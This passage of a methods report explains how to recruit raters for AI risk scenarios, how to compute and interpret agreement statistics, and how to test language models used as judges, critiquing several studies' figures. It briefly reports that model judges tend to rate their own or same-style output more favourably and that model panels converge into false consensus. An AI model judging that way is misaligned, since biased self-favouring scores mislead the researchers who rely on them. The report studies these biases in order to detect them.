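Crowd workers screened for expertise are the easiest raters to find in large numbers. Govers and colleagues drew five raters for each item from a pool of 90 people on Prolific, all of whom used AI at least three times a week and worked in law or AI engineering. Fröhling and colleagues required two or three years of relevant experience, depending on the profession. These screens rely largely on self-reports and select more for knowledge of AI than for knowledge of the harm. A software engineer can judge whether a chatbot's wording is confusing, but probably doesn't know what happens to someone who takes a double dose of blood-pressure tablets. Most raters without this knowledge will still rate severity unless the form offers a "cannot judge" option.

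Specialists are worth hiring when a mistake in judgement would be hard to detect. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated 90 conversations between a chatbot and a simulated user who might be at risk of suicide, and their consensus became the standard for checking a language model's ratings. Lay raters might have missed a warning sign that a clinician would notice, and agreement among them wouldn't have revealed the error. But specialists are scarce, and they may understand a harm without knowing the product involved, as with a pharmacist who has never used a companion chatbot.

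People exposed to the harm know how they use a system in practice. The workers recruited by La Malfa and colleagues could tell whether a scenario fitted their job, whereas an outsider would have to guess. Zhou and colleagues recruited 40 young chatbot users, 13 of whom had experienced some harm from technology, but asked them to come up with risks rather than rate them.

Personal experience is a poor guide to how common a harm is. Someone who has taken the wrong dose after talking to a chatbot knows that this can happen, but not how often it happens to others. The higher harm ratings from people who have experienced online toxicity could reflect better knowledge or greater sensitivity, and the ratings alone can't show which. Rating scenarios can also distress people who have experienced similar harms. Fröhling and colleagues briefed their raters before showing them material about griefbots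 and the Death App, and anyone recruiting bereaved or suicidal people would need much stronger safeguards.

Different groups are best suited to different scales, so a study of the companion chatbot should divide the work. Pharmacists and doctors would rate severity, and estimate probability where there are no records. People who build or test chatbots would rate uniqueness. Both clinicians and regular users, including some who ask about medicines, would rate plausibility, because each scenario depends on what happens in the conversation and then in the body. The researcher should publish the two groups' plausibility scores separately, since an average would hide cases where users find a scenario believable and clinicians don't. Asking both groups which step they doubt would help to resolve such disagreements.

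## Measuring how far raters agree

After collecting the ratings, the researcher needs to find out how much they depend on who gave them. The many measures of agreement can give very different results for the same ratings because they differ in what counts as disagreement. A report of "good agreement" is therefore little use unless it names the measure.

### Seven results from one set of ratings

Suppose two raters score the severity of four companion-chatbot risks from 1 to 5:

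| Risk | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Taking medicine incorrectly | 5 | 4 |
| Over-reliance on the chatbot | 4 | 3 |
| Leak of private conversations | 3 | 1 |
| Overload that stops the service | 2 | 2 |

Rater B's scores are one point lower on average, but the two raters put the risks in nearly the same order.

Percentage agreement is the share of scenarios to which both raters give the same score. Here it is one in four, or 25%. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for how far apart the raters' scores are when they differ, or for agreement by chance.

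Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater gave each score as often as before, but at random. Both raters gave one 2, one 3 and one 4, so the chance of a match is 1/16 for each of those scores, or 0.1875 in total. Kappa is (0.25 − 0.1875) ÷ (1 − 0.1875), or 0.08, which is barely better than chance. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more raters. Both measures suit categories with no order, such as types of risk. They are too strict for a five-point scale. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that they treat a one-point gap and a four-point gap as equally bad.

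Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

κ = 1 − (average observed penalty ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is often the square of the gap between two scores. The gaps in the table are 1, 1, 2 and 0, so the average penalty is 1.5. Pairing each of Rater A's scores with each of Rater B's gives an average penalty of 3.5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1.5 ÷ 3.5, or 0.57. If the penalty is just the gap, the result drops to 0.33, so researchers have to state which penalty they used. Weighted kappa also handles only two raters at a time. In *SHOE* (2026), a paper on evaluating image-recognition systems, five annotators scored items from 0 to 4, and the researchers calculated weighted kappa for every pair. The results ranged from 0.51 to 0.65 and averaged 0.59.

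Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings, which makes it useful when each rater sees only part of a list:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha's chance figure comes from pooling all the scores and comparing every pair, whoever gave them. With squared gaps it is 3.43 for the table, so alpha is 1 − 1.5 ÷ 3.43, or 0.56. The researcher again has to choose how to measure a gap. Treating all unequal scores as equally far apart gives an alpha of 0.16. The ordinal version gives 0.60. It measures the gap between two scores by how many of the pooled scores lie between them, so it doesn't assume equal steps, which makes it the best choice for most risk rubrics. *SHOE* reports an "ordinal" alpha of 0.566, but its formula squares the plain gap between scores, which assumes equal steps.

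The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between scenarios, as opposed to differences between raters and random error. One common version is:

ICC = (MS scenarios − MS residual) ÷ (MS scenarios + (k − 1) × MS residual)

MS stands for mean square, a measure of variation, and k is the number of raters. The residual is the variation left after allowing for each scenario's average and each rater's strictness. In the table the mean squares are 3 and 0.33, so the ICC is 2.67 ÷ 3.33, or 0.80. This version measures consistency, so it ignores a constant difference in strictness. Another version measures absolute agreement and counts that difference as disagreement, which lowers the result to 0.64. Researchers sometimes confuse the two. For example, *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) gives the consistency formula but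 describes it as measuring "absolute consistency". Both versions assume that the steps on the scale are equal.

Kendall's W measures only whether raters put the scenarios in the same order:

W = 12S ÷ (m² × (n³ − n))

There are m raters and n scenarios. To find S, the researcher converts each rater's scores to ranks, adds up the ranks for each scenario, then sums the squared differences between those totals and their average. The totals in the table are 8, 6, 3 and 3, with an average of 5, so S is 9 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 18. W is 216 ÷ 240, or 0.90. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for checking medical data, prints this formula but describes the totals as sums of ratings, although the formula is correct only for ranks.

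The results for the same eight scores are:

| Measure | Result | Takes account of the size of gaps | Penalises a constant difference in strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 25% | No | Yes |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.08 | No | Yes |
| Weighted kappa, squared gaps | 0.57 | Yes | Yes |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared gaps | 0.56 | Yes | Yes |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.64 | Yes | Yes |
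| ICC, consistency | 0.80 | Yes | No |
| Kendall's W | 0.90 | No | No |

A researcher could choose whichever number looks best. Verbal labels add to the problem. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* treats an alpha above 0.667 as acceptable and an ICC above 0.75 as excellent, so these ratings would be unacceptable by alpha and excellent by ICC. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) notes that such thresholds are not universally accepted and that scores on different measures aren't always comparable.

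The measure of agreement should match how the scores will be used. If they are used to rank risks, W or the consistency ICC is appropriate. If they are used to discard risks below a cut-off, the researcher should measure agreement on which risks to keep. With a cut-off of 3, Rater A keeps three risks and Rater B keeps two, and they agree on three of the four decisions.

### When nearly everything passes

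Two annotators for *ForesightSafety-SAGE* scored 160 model-written test scenarios from 1 to 5 for realism, tool design and whether the risk label was correct. The researchers counted an annotator's judgement as a pass if all three scores were at least 3. The annotators' pass/fail results matched on 147 scenarios, or 91.9%.

According to the paper's other figures, the annotators made 320 judgements, of which 307 were passes and 13 were fails. They disagreed on 13 scenarios, and each disagreement consists of one pass and one fail. The disagreements therefore account for all 13 fails, so both annotators passed every scenario they agreed on.

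Two people who each pass about 96% of scenarios at random will agree about 92% of the time, so the observed agreement is no better than chance. Kappa is between −0.04 and 0, depending on how many of the fails came from each annotator. The table compares this result with two invented ones that have the same raw agreement. The last column shows the share of all fails where the other annotator also failed the scenario.

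| | Both pass | Both fail | Disagree | Raw agreement | Kappa | Fails matched by the other annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 147 | 0 | 13 | 91.9% | −0.04 to 0 | 0% |
| Invented, few bad scenarios | 145 | 2 | 13 | 91.9% | 0.19 | 24% |
| Invented, more bad scenarios | 120 | 27 | 13 | 91.9% | 0.75 | 81% |

Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains that it arises when the agreement expected by chance is high, which leaves raters little room to improve on chance. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear once one of two outcomes accounts for more than 60% of cases. Most plausibility checks will exceed that threshold, because a decent generator produces mostly plausible scenarios.

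*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement in a way that is less sensitive to lopsided results. AC1 is about 0.91 for both the actual result and the first invented one, and 0.88 for the second, so it is highest where the annotators could hardly agree on any bad scenarios. AC1 is a reasonable measure of how often two raters will make the same decision, but a poor guide to whether they can pick out the same bad scenarios, which is the purpose of a filter. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns that the usual labels for kappa can't be applied to AC1.

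Careful annotators could still produce a kappa of zero, because the researchers had already filtered the scenarios and there may have been few bad ones left to find. The result is imprecise because it depends on only 13 fails, but it counts against strong agreement. If the true kappa were 0.5, we would expect the two annotators to agree on about three fails. The three original five-point scores would have been more informative than the pass/fail decisions, but the paper gives only their averages.

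The same paper contains a lower agreement figure that is probably better evidence of reliability. Pairs of annotators labelled 160 records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe and agreed on 128, or 80%. The paper doesn't report what share of these labels were "unsafe". If the share was about 47%, the average in the main experiment, chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa about 0.6.

*Generation and annotation of item usage scenarios in e-commerce* (Hagiri, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) is a larger example from outside risk assessment. GPT-4o-mini wrote 2,925 scenarios for using household products, and three people judged whether each one was implausible.

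| People who marked it implausible | Scenarios | Number to expect if the votes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,426 | 2,369 |
| 1 | 410 | 517 |
| 2 | 82 | 38 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 |

All three people accepted 82.9% of the scenarios. But the average person rejected only 6.8%, so all three would have accepted about 81% even if their votes had been unrelated. Fleiss' kappa, calculated from the table, is about 0.11. The agreement isn't entirely luck, because 89 scenarios had at least two rejections, and chance alone would produce about 39.

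With agreement this low, the number of scenarios discarded depends heavily on the rule for combining votes. Discarding every scenario that any rater rejected would remove 499, discarding those that a majority rejected would remove 89, and discarding only those that all raters rejected would remove seven. The 82.9% figure fairly describes how this panel voted, but a different panel could have rejected a largely different set of scenarios.

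### Interpreting a Kendall's W of 0.71

Govers and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.69 to 0.85, and 0.71 overall, with five raters per item, and call this "substantial agreement". That label is familiar from Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, which researchers apply to kappa. It can't be applied directly to W, because W averages 0.2 for five unrelated raters, whereas kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict.

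A more intuitive figure is the average rank correlation between pairs of raters, which is 1 when two raters use the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. For m raters it is:

average rank correlation = (m × W − 1) ÷ (m − 1)

For five raters, a W of 0.71 corresponds to an average correlation between pairs of raters of (5 × 0.71 − 1) ÷ 4, or 0.64. This is respectable agreement for judgements of this kind. The same W indicates weaker agreement when there are fewer raters, and for two raters the correlation is only 0.42.

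Raters can have a perfect W and still disagree about how high the scores should be. If one rater gives three risks scores of 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, W is 1. The W that Govers and colleagues report therefore supports claims about which items scored higher, but not claims that a particular risk deserves a 4.

Ties are a further difficulty, especially for novelty and uniqueness, which had only three points. A rater who scores 30 items on a three-point scale has to give many of them the same score, and tied items share a rank. The basic formula then can't reach 1. If five raters agree completely and put ten items in each category, it gives 0.89. If they agree completely but put 24 items in one category and three in each of the others, it gives only 0.49. A standard correction restores both results to 1:

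W = 12S ÷ (m² × (n³ − n) − m × ΣT)

For each rater, T is the sum of t³ − t over the groups of tied items, where t is the number of items in a group. ΣT is the sum of T over all raters. Many statistics programs apply the correction for ties automatically, but the paper doesn't mention ties, so readers can't tell whether the reported figures are corrected.

The formula also assumes that every rater has ranked every item. The five experts for each item came from a pool of 90, so if all 90 rated equal numbers of items, each saw about one item in 18. There are versions of W for incomplete rankings, but the researchers don't say whether they used one. One shortcut is to put the five scores for each item in five columns and treat each column as one rater. Each column then mixes the scores of many people, so an item can rank highly just because a lenient person rated it, which would usually make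 W too low.

Combining the scales could make W too high. Probability scores in this study averaged between 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale, while novelty scores averaged about 2 on a three-point scale. If the researchers ranked raw scores from all the scales together, almost every rater's probability scores would rank above their novelty scores, and W would rise even without agreement about the items themselves. Nothing in the paper suggests that they did this, but it doesn't describe the calculation or explain whether the range of 0.69 to 0.85 covers different scales, workshops or something else.

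A separate agreement figure for each scale would have removed most of this uncertainty. It would have been particularly useful for novelty, where risks from teams with and without AI assistance scored about the same on the chatbot task. The risks may have been equally novel, or the raters may have judged novelty too inconsistently to reveal a difference. Krippendorff's alpha would have been a simpler choice, since it handles ties and missing ratings.

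### One rating and the average of several

Most studies use the average of several ratings, which is more reliable than a single rating because individual errors partly cancel out. The ICC has separate versions for single and averaged ratings. For the four risks scored earlier, the consistency ICC is 0.80 for a single rating and 0.89 for the average of the two ratings.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability:

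R = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the average rank correlation of 0.64 in the study by Govers and colleagues is sound, the average of five ratings has a reliability of about 0.90 (3.2 ÷ 3.56). For the product-use scenarios, the average of three votes has a reliability of only about 0.28.

Turning the formula round gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability R:

k = R × (1 − r) ÷ (r × (1 − R))

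Suppose one plausibility rating has a reliability of 0.30 in a pilot study. To reach 0.8, the full study would need 0.8 × 0.7 ÷ (0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 9.3 raters, rounded up to ten. The table applies the formula to this and other cases.

| Reliability of one rating | Raters needed for 0.8 | Raters needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (product-use votes) | 33 | 73 |
| 0.20 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.30 (invented pilot) | 10 | 21 |
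| 0.50 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.64 (average rank correlation for W = 0.71) | 3 | 6 |

The formula makes a pilot study worthwhile. A researcher can have ten people rate 30 scenarios, calculate the reliability of a single rating on each scale, and then use the formula to work out how many raters the full study needs. If it needs 33, improving the question is probably cheaper than recruiting more people.

The pilot scenarios have to be as varied as those in the full study, because reliability depends on how much the scenarios differ. Suppose the scenarios' true severity and the raters' errors each have a variance of 1. The reliability of one rating is then 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5. If the researcher removes the mildest and most extreme scenarios, the true variance might fall to 0.25, and reliability to 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2. The raters are as accurate as before, but the remaining scenarios are harder to tell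 apart. Including absurd scenarios in the pilot has the opposite effect and makes the raters look better than they are.

The formula also assumes that raters make independent errors. Adding raters doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share, and it helps less if they discuss the scenarios first, because their ratings are then no longer independent. If the method includes discussion, the researcher should collect and report ratings from before it starts.

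### Error and information in disagreement

Averaging ratings makes sense when disagreement is random error. But as James argues, disagreement can also come from unclear instructions, an ambiguous item or a real difference of opinion, and in those cases researchers can learn something from it that they would miss by looking only at the average.

The product-use study shows how hard it can be to identify why raters differ. Individual rejection rates ranged from 2.4% to 21.5%. Hagiri and colleagues conclude that perceptions of plausibility are highly subjective. That may be true, but there are other explanations. The 15 participants worked in five groups that judged different products, so some may have received worse scenarios than others. Each person also had nearly 600 scenarios to read and marked only those that seemed unlikely, so an unmarked scenario could mean that the participant found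 it plausible or had stopped paying attention. Requiring an answer for every scenario would have helped to distinguish the two.

The question was also ambiguous. Participants used the same mark for unrealistic scenarios and for inappropriate uses of the product. When the researchers reviewed the 89 scenarios that at least two people had rejected, they classified only eight as unrealistic. Another 35 involved an inappropriate use, such as draining food on kitchen floor mats, and 21 didn't describe a use at all, such as choosing a soap for a baby with allergies. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been about what counts as a usage scenario, which clearer instructions could fix.

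A lone dissenter may also know something that the others don't. If two raters accept the medication scenario and a pharmacist rejects a step in it as physically impossible, a majority vote gives the wrong answer. The researchers did not review the 410 product-use scenarios that only one person rejected, so nobody knows how many of those people had a good reason. A short explanation is worth requesting with every low score, particularly for plausibility.

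Differences in severity scores are more likely to reflect raters' values. Two people can agree that a user will spend four hours a day with a companion chatbot and see fewer friends, and still disagree about how bad that is. Averaging their scores doesn't remove any error, and an average of 3 from scores of 1 and 5 may represent nobody's opinion.

A simple way to tell error from opinion is to show each rater a few of the same scenarios again a week or two later. If people often change their own scores, much of the disagreement between them is probably noise. If they repeat their scores but still differ from each other, the disagreement is stable and needs an explanation. The pattern of scores provides further clues:

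| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is lower on almost every scenario | Different strictness | Keep the scores, but allow for each rater's average in the analysis |
| Raters contradict their own earlier scores | Inattention or a question that is too hard | Shorten the task, simplify the question or add raters |
| Disagreement is concentrated in a few scenarios | Ambiguous text | Ask raters how they read it, then rewrite it and collect new scores |
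| One rater gives a specific objection | Special knowledge or a misunderstanding | Check the objection before combining the scores |
| Stable groups of raters differ | Different experience or values | Report each group separately |

High agreement can also have bad causes. James notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which may increase agreement, and that experts with similar backgrounds may share the same biases. Vague anchors can also raise agreement if everyone responds to them by choosing the middle of the scale. Researchers should be especially careful about removing raters who disagree with the rest, because this raises the coefficient even when those raters were right. They should therefore base exclusions on attention checks, using rules set before they see the scores.

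### What to report

A study should report agreement separately for each scale, since raters may agree about severity but have no shared idea of novelty. For ordinal scales, the most useful single measure is the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha. Studies that rely on average scores should also report the ICC for the average and state which version they used. If each scenario has a different set of raters, they should use the one-way version, which James lists as ICC(1,k).

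Every coefficient needs a confidence interval. A common way to calculate one is to draw scenarios at random from the study, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original, and then recalculate the coefficient. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval can be wide even with 160 scenarios. For the invented result with a kappa of 0.75, it runs from roughly 0.63 to 0.88.

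Readers also need to see how often raters used each point on the scale, because they can't recognise the kappa paradox without it. For pass/fail decisions, the researcher should publish the table of joint passes, joint fails and disagreements. The table takes one line, and anyone can calculate other agreement measures from it.

An invented report for the companion chatbot might read:

> Forty raters each scored the severity of 12 scenarios from a set of 60, and each scenario received eight ratings. Ordinal alpha was 0.45 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.54). The estimated reliability of the eight-rater average was 0.87. Individual raters' average scores ranged from 2.1 to 3.8. In seven scenarios, at least two raters chose 1 and at least two chose 5. We list these scenarios with the raters' reasons.

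The researcher should publish the individual ratings as well, with a code in place of each rater's name. Other people can then check the calculations, try a different measure, or find out whether one unusually strict rater changed the result.

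## Using language models as raters and testing their scores

An LLM judge is a language model that scores scenarios with a rubric, as a human rater would. Researchers use LLM judges mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. Barnett and colleagues paid each rater $3 to rate six stories, or 50 cents a story. At that price, it would cost about $25,000 to have six people rate each of the 8,356 workplace scenarios that La Malfa and colleagues generated. A model can rate them all for a small fraction of that. But a model usually returns a score even when it has no basis for one, so researchers have to test how far they can trust the scores.

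### Setting up an LLM judge

The prompt should contain the same rubric that human raters receive, including the anchors and the "cannot judge" option. If the wording differs, a gap between human and model scores could be due to the wording rather than the rater. Barnett and colleagues gave the model a longer definition of plausibility than they gave people. Their prompt also warned that wrong scores would "misallocate resources during an escalating information crisis". The human raters' questions did not include this warning, which could have raised or lowered the model's scores.

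The next choice is whether to ask for one scale at a time or all of them together. Each part of a language model's answer depends on what it has already written, so if severity comes first, the severity score can influence the plausibility score. Barnett and colleagues asked for 15 scores in one answer, three from each of five imaginary judges, and told the model to keep them independent. That instruction can't guarantee independence, because the model produces the fifth judge's scores with the other four judges' scores already in the answer. Separate requests are safer but cost more. A researcher can score 50 scenarios both ways and use the cheaper method if the results barely differ. Each scenario should also have its own request, so that the model doesn't score it by comparison with the previous one.

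A model can give different scores to the same prompt, so the researcher should run each scenario several times and report the spread. If the scores for one scenario range from 2 to 5, a single run is close to useless. Identical scores show only that the model is consistent, since it can make the same mistake every time. The researcher should also record the exact model version, because an updated version may score differently.

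The judge should come from a different model family than the generator because, as La Malfa and colleagues note, models tend to score their own output more favourably. Barnett and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini both to rewrite stories and to rate them. They argue that any favouritism would inflate every policy's apparent benefit and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. This holds only if the inflation is equal for all policies, but the inflation might be greater where the model rewrote more of the original text.

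Another precaution is to use several judges. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 to score the social harm in 11 models' answers to 901 sensitive prompts, without telling the judges which model had written each answer. When the judges differed, it gave extra weight to the highest score, so harm scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 combined to about 0.60 instead of the plain average of 0.40. This helps find harms that other judges might miss, but it also lets one erratic judge raise many scores. Two of the judges were among the 11 models under test, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the lowest harm scores by a wide margin. That result may be correct, but a judge may still favour text in its own style even when the names are hidden. Recalculating the scores without Claude as a judge is a simple check.

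Finally, the researcher needs human ratings of a random sample of scenarios. Some of these ratings can guide changes to the prompt, but the rest should stay unused until the prompt is final. If the researcher adjusts the prompt to fit a set of ratings and then tests it on the same set, the result will overstate the model's accuracy.

### Workers and a model rate workplace scenarios

La Malfa and colleagues generated their scenarios with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Forty-five workers each rated ten scenarios about their own job, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated the full set. Both used the same ten five-point scales. The averages for six of them were as follows:

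| Scale | Workers | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 | +0.78 |
| Connection to the job task | 3.94 | 4.60 | +0.66 |
| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 | −0.32 |
| Actionability | 3.62 | 3.37 | −0.25 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 | −1.16 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 | −1.72 |

The workers' column covers about 100 scenarios, while the model's covers all 8,356. Using the model's scores for only the scenarios the workers rated would make the comparison fairer. It would also show whether the model and the workers doubted the same scenarios, which the averages can't show.

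The researchers suggest that the model rated the scenarios as less novel because it recognised familiar patterns from the vast amounts of text it was trained on. They take this as a sign that the scenarios are well grounded. Their explanation is reasonable, but several others also fit the ratings.

One possible reason for the different scores is that the workers and the model used different reference sets, in which case both scores could be right. A nurse asked whether a risk is rare will probably think of what colleagues talk about, whereas the model's answer draws on text from every profession and from research on AI.

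The workers and the model may also have used the scale differently. The workers' averages for originality and rarity are almost exactly 3, which might mean that they found half the scenarios new or that many of them had no opinion and chose the middle. The model's averages are closer to the ends of the scale for four of the six questions. But a tendency to exaggerate can't explain the whole gap. It would turn a 4 into a 5 and a 2 into a 1, but leave a neutral average of 3 roughly where it was, not lower it to 1.28.

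The model's score on one scale may also have affected its scores on others. If it scored all ten scales in one answer, giving a 5 for plausibility could have made it more likely to give a 1 for rarity, since harms that arise easily are seldom rare. Alternatively, the low scores may be accurate, because the researchers designed their prompt to avoid highly speculative scenarios.

Two small experiments would help to separate these explanations. The first is to ask the model whether most nurses would have heard of the risk. If its scores move towards the workers', the reference set was probably the cause. The second is to include unfamiliar risks that came to light after the model's training ended. If the model also gives these a 1 for rarity, the reason can't be that they were in its training data.

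To check the judge's consistency, La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-4o re-rate 370 randomly chosen scenarios. GPT-4o and the original judge rarely gave exactly the same score. When the researchers grouped the five-point scale into positive, neutral and negative bands, the two models chose the same band for 98.9% of scenarios on plausibility and 98.1% on connection to the task. The researchers conclude that the models agreed on the underlying judgement.

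These percentages are weak evidence, because raters who give nearly everything a high score nearly always agree. An average of 4.81 is possible only if at least 90% of scenarios scored 4 or 5, so the bands had little room to differ. Originality and rarity would have been a harder test, but the paper's main text gives no band figures for them.

Grouping scores into bands also hides a difference between the models. Gemini must have given mostly 5s for plausibility to average 4.81. If GPT-4o nearly always chose the same band as Gemini but rarely the same score, it must have given mostly 4s and averaged perhaps 4.2 or 4.3, which is closer to the workers' average than to Gemini's. So if the remark about exact scores applies to plausibility, choosing a different model could change the average about as much as replacing the workers with a model did.

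### From 234 people to five simulated judges

The LLM judge in the study by Barnett and colleagues builds on *Simulating Policy Impacts*, in which all the raters were people. GPT-4 wrote stories about harms from AI in the news media, such as sensationalism and job losses. It then rewrote each story as if Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets transparency rules for certain AI systems, were in force. The researchers checked that the stories showed the intended harms and kept 117 pairs. They recruited 234 people to rate three pairs each, so six people rated every pair. Half the raters saw the original story first, and half saw the rewritten version first.

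The rule lowered average severity by 0.38, from 3.66 for the original stories. It lowered magnitude by 0.23, from 3.79, and plausibility by only 0.03, from 3.94. Severity fell most clearly for stories about labour, politics and media quality. For education, security and social cohesion, the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

However, GPT-4 wrote the rule's success or failure into each story. In one original, an invented scandal spreads until a political candidate drops out. In the rewritten version, the article has an "AI-generated" tag and all the readers heed the fact-checks, so raters were almost bound to find it less severe. Only the study's plausibility score addressed whether real readers would notice the tag.

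Barnett and colleagues wanted to compare combinations of policies instead of a single rule. For political manipulation alone, they had 31 possible measures, which can be combined in more than 2 billion ways. They searched these combinations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best-scoring sets of measures. Each set needs three stories rewritten and scored again, which is far too much work for a human panel.

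The researchers developed the judge on the 234 stories from the earlier study (117 originals and 117 rewrites), using 80% to refine the prompt and 20% to check it. For the final test, they recruited 109 new people to rate 18 stories, which gave about 36 ratings per story. They tried eight OpenAI models with a prompt that described five judges: a venture capitalist, a concerned citizen with children, a media manager, a foresight analyst and a professor. No single combination of model and prompt was best on all three scales, so the researchers could use some judges' scores for severity and others' for plausibility.

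The scores from the best model, o3-mini, correlated with the average human rating at 0.794 for severity, 0.707 for magnitude and 0.616 for plausibility, where 1 would be a perfect match in relative scores. With only 18 stories, the 95% intervals are wide, running from about 0.52 to 0.92 for severity and from 0.21 to 0.84 for plausibility. The stories appear to be the same ones that the earlier study used for these three harms. If so, the researchers may have refined the prompt on some of them, although the ratings in the test were new.

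The test also correlates the scores of separate stories, whereas the algorithm relies on the change in score between an original and its rewrite. A judge could rank stories well by severity and still be poor at estimating how much a policy helps. The 18 stories should form nine pairs, so the researchers could have compared the model's changes in score with people's, though nine is few. Checking these changes is more important because the algorithm searches for the highest score, which tends to pick sets whose benefit the judge overestimates. People should therefore rate the winning stories before anyone relies on the result.

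Barnett and colleagues also repeated some of the scoring with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models consistently gave lower scores than o3-mini, but the change in score between originals and rewrites did not differ significantly between models. The choice of model therefore seems to matter less for comparing policies than for applying fixed cut-offs. For example, a rule that drops stories scoring below 3 for plausibility would remove more of them with a stricter model.

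### Lower accuracy where people disagree

On all three scales, the model's errors were larger for stories on which people's ratings varied more. The researchers take this as a sign that the model matches the average of a large, varied group better than the views of any small one. But part of the pattern would appear even with a perfect judge, because the average of a few conflicting ratings is inaccurate. With six raters, the standard error of the average is about 0.5 if their scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, and about 0.2 if the standard deviation is 0.5.

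The same effect may explain the odd result that the judge did better in the final test than on the ratings used to develop it. Agreement in the older ratings was very low, with an average reliability of 0.07. If this is the reliability of a single rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.31 for the average of six ratings and 0.73 for the average of 36. Even a perfect judge's expected correlation can't exceed the square root of the reliability, which is about 0.56 for the older ratings and 0.85 for the new ones. On these assumptions, the correlation of 0.794 for severity is close to the limit, while the 0.616 for plausibility is further below it.

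An LLM judge is therefore most useful for scenarios on which people would broadly agree. When people disagree about a scenario, even a perfect prediction of their average rating would hide the disagreement. Researchers can have two or three people rate every scenario that matters to a decision, and recruit a larger panel when those ratings are far apart.

### Agreement among models

Fröhling and colleagues compared how three models and three of the researchers sorted 75 consequences into risks, benefits and unclear cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.91 among the models and 0.73 among the researchers. Alpha measures only whether raters give the same answers, so three copies of one model could score 1 and all be wrong. The models' higher alpha therefore does not show that they were more accurate than the researchers.

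The researchers checked the models' accuracy against the majority vote of the three people. The models' F1-scores, which combine how many items of each type a model finds with how many of its labels are correct, were 0.86, 0.88 and 0.91 out of 1. The model used in the study, which scored 0.86, found all 25 of the risks that people had identified. Only this comparison with people shows that the models were fairly accurate on this task.

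High agreement between raters can be a bad sign. Suppose three raters label scenarios as plausible or implausible, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three agree on only 52% of scenarios, but the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, they agree on every scenario, but the majority is right only 80% of the time.

Models are likely to share mistakes because their developers train them on much of the same text. Giving one model several roles doesn't solve this. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used the Delphi method with panels of five model "experts", such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. On questions about ransomware, first estimates from the same model in different roles were 2.4 percentage points apart on average, and this gap shrank to 0.5 points after the experts had read a summary of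 the group's answers. Estimates from different models in the same role were 4.8 points apart at first and still 4.4 points apart after the summary.

The shrinking gap makes the panel look more certain without adding evidence. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that conformity can lead agents to reinforce one another's errors and create a "dangerous false consensus". Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between different models, rather than by the final spread. By that standard, the five judges in the study by Barnett and colleagues count as closer to one independent rater than five.

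### Checkable stand-ins

Most risk scenarios have no known correct rating, so Lorenz and Fritz propose tests that any valid rater, human or model, should pass. Passing them all is evidence that a rater is valid but not proof, and failing even one is strong evidence that it isn't.

The first test is to have raters estimate similar quantities that the researcher can check. Lorenz and Fritz used three published tests of how well AI agents find and exploit software flaws. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' results, and asked for the missing figure. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between the estimates and the true rates was 0.91 to 0.98. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents.

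However, these correlations come from filling one gap in a table of closely related results, not from rating risk scenarios. In one of the three tests, the panel's largest error was for an agent that outperformed all the others, which required the panel to extrapolate beyond the range it had seen. Estimating the rate of an unprecedented harm is more like that extrapolation than like filling a gap.

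Some of the high figures also reflect easy distinctions. In BountyBench, one of the three tests, agents attempt three types of task that differ greatly in difficulty. The overall correlation was at least 0.95 for both models, but the average within each type was 0.71. A study of risk scenarios could have the same problem if it mixes trivial and catastrophic harms, because almost any rater can tell those apart.

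The panel's uncertainty ranges were less accurate than its estimates. Each model expert gave a range of plausible values, and these ranges contained the true figure in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. A researcher who asks an LLM judge for a surprisingly high value, as recommended earlier for probability, should therefore check how often the stand-ins' true values exceed it.

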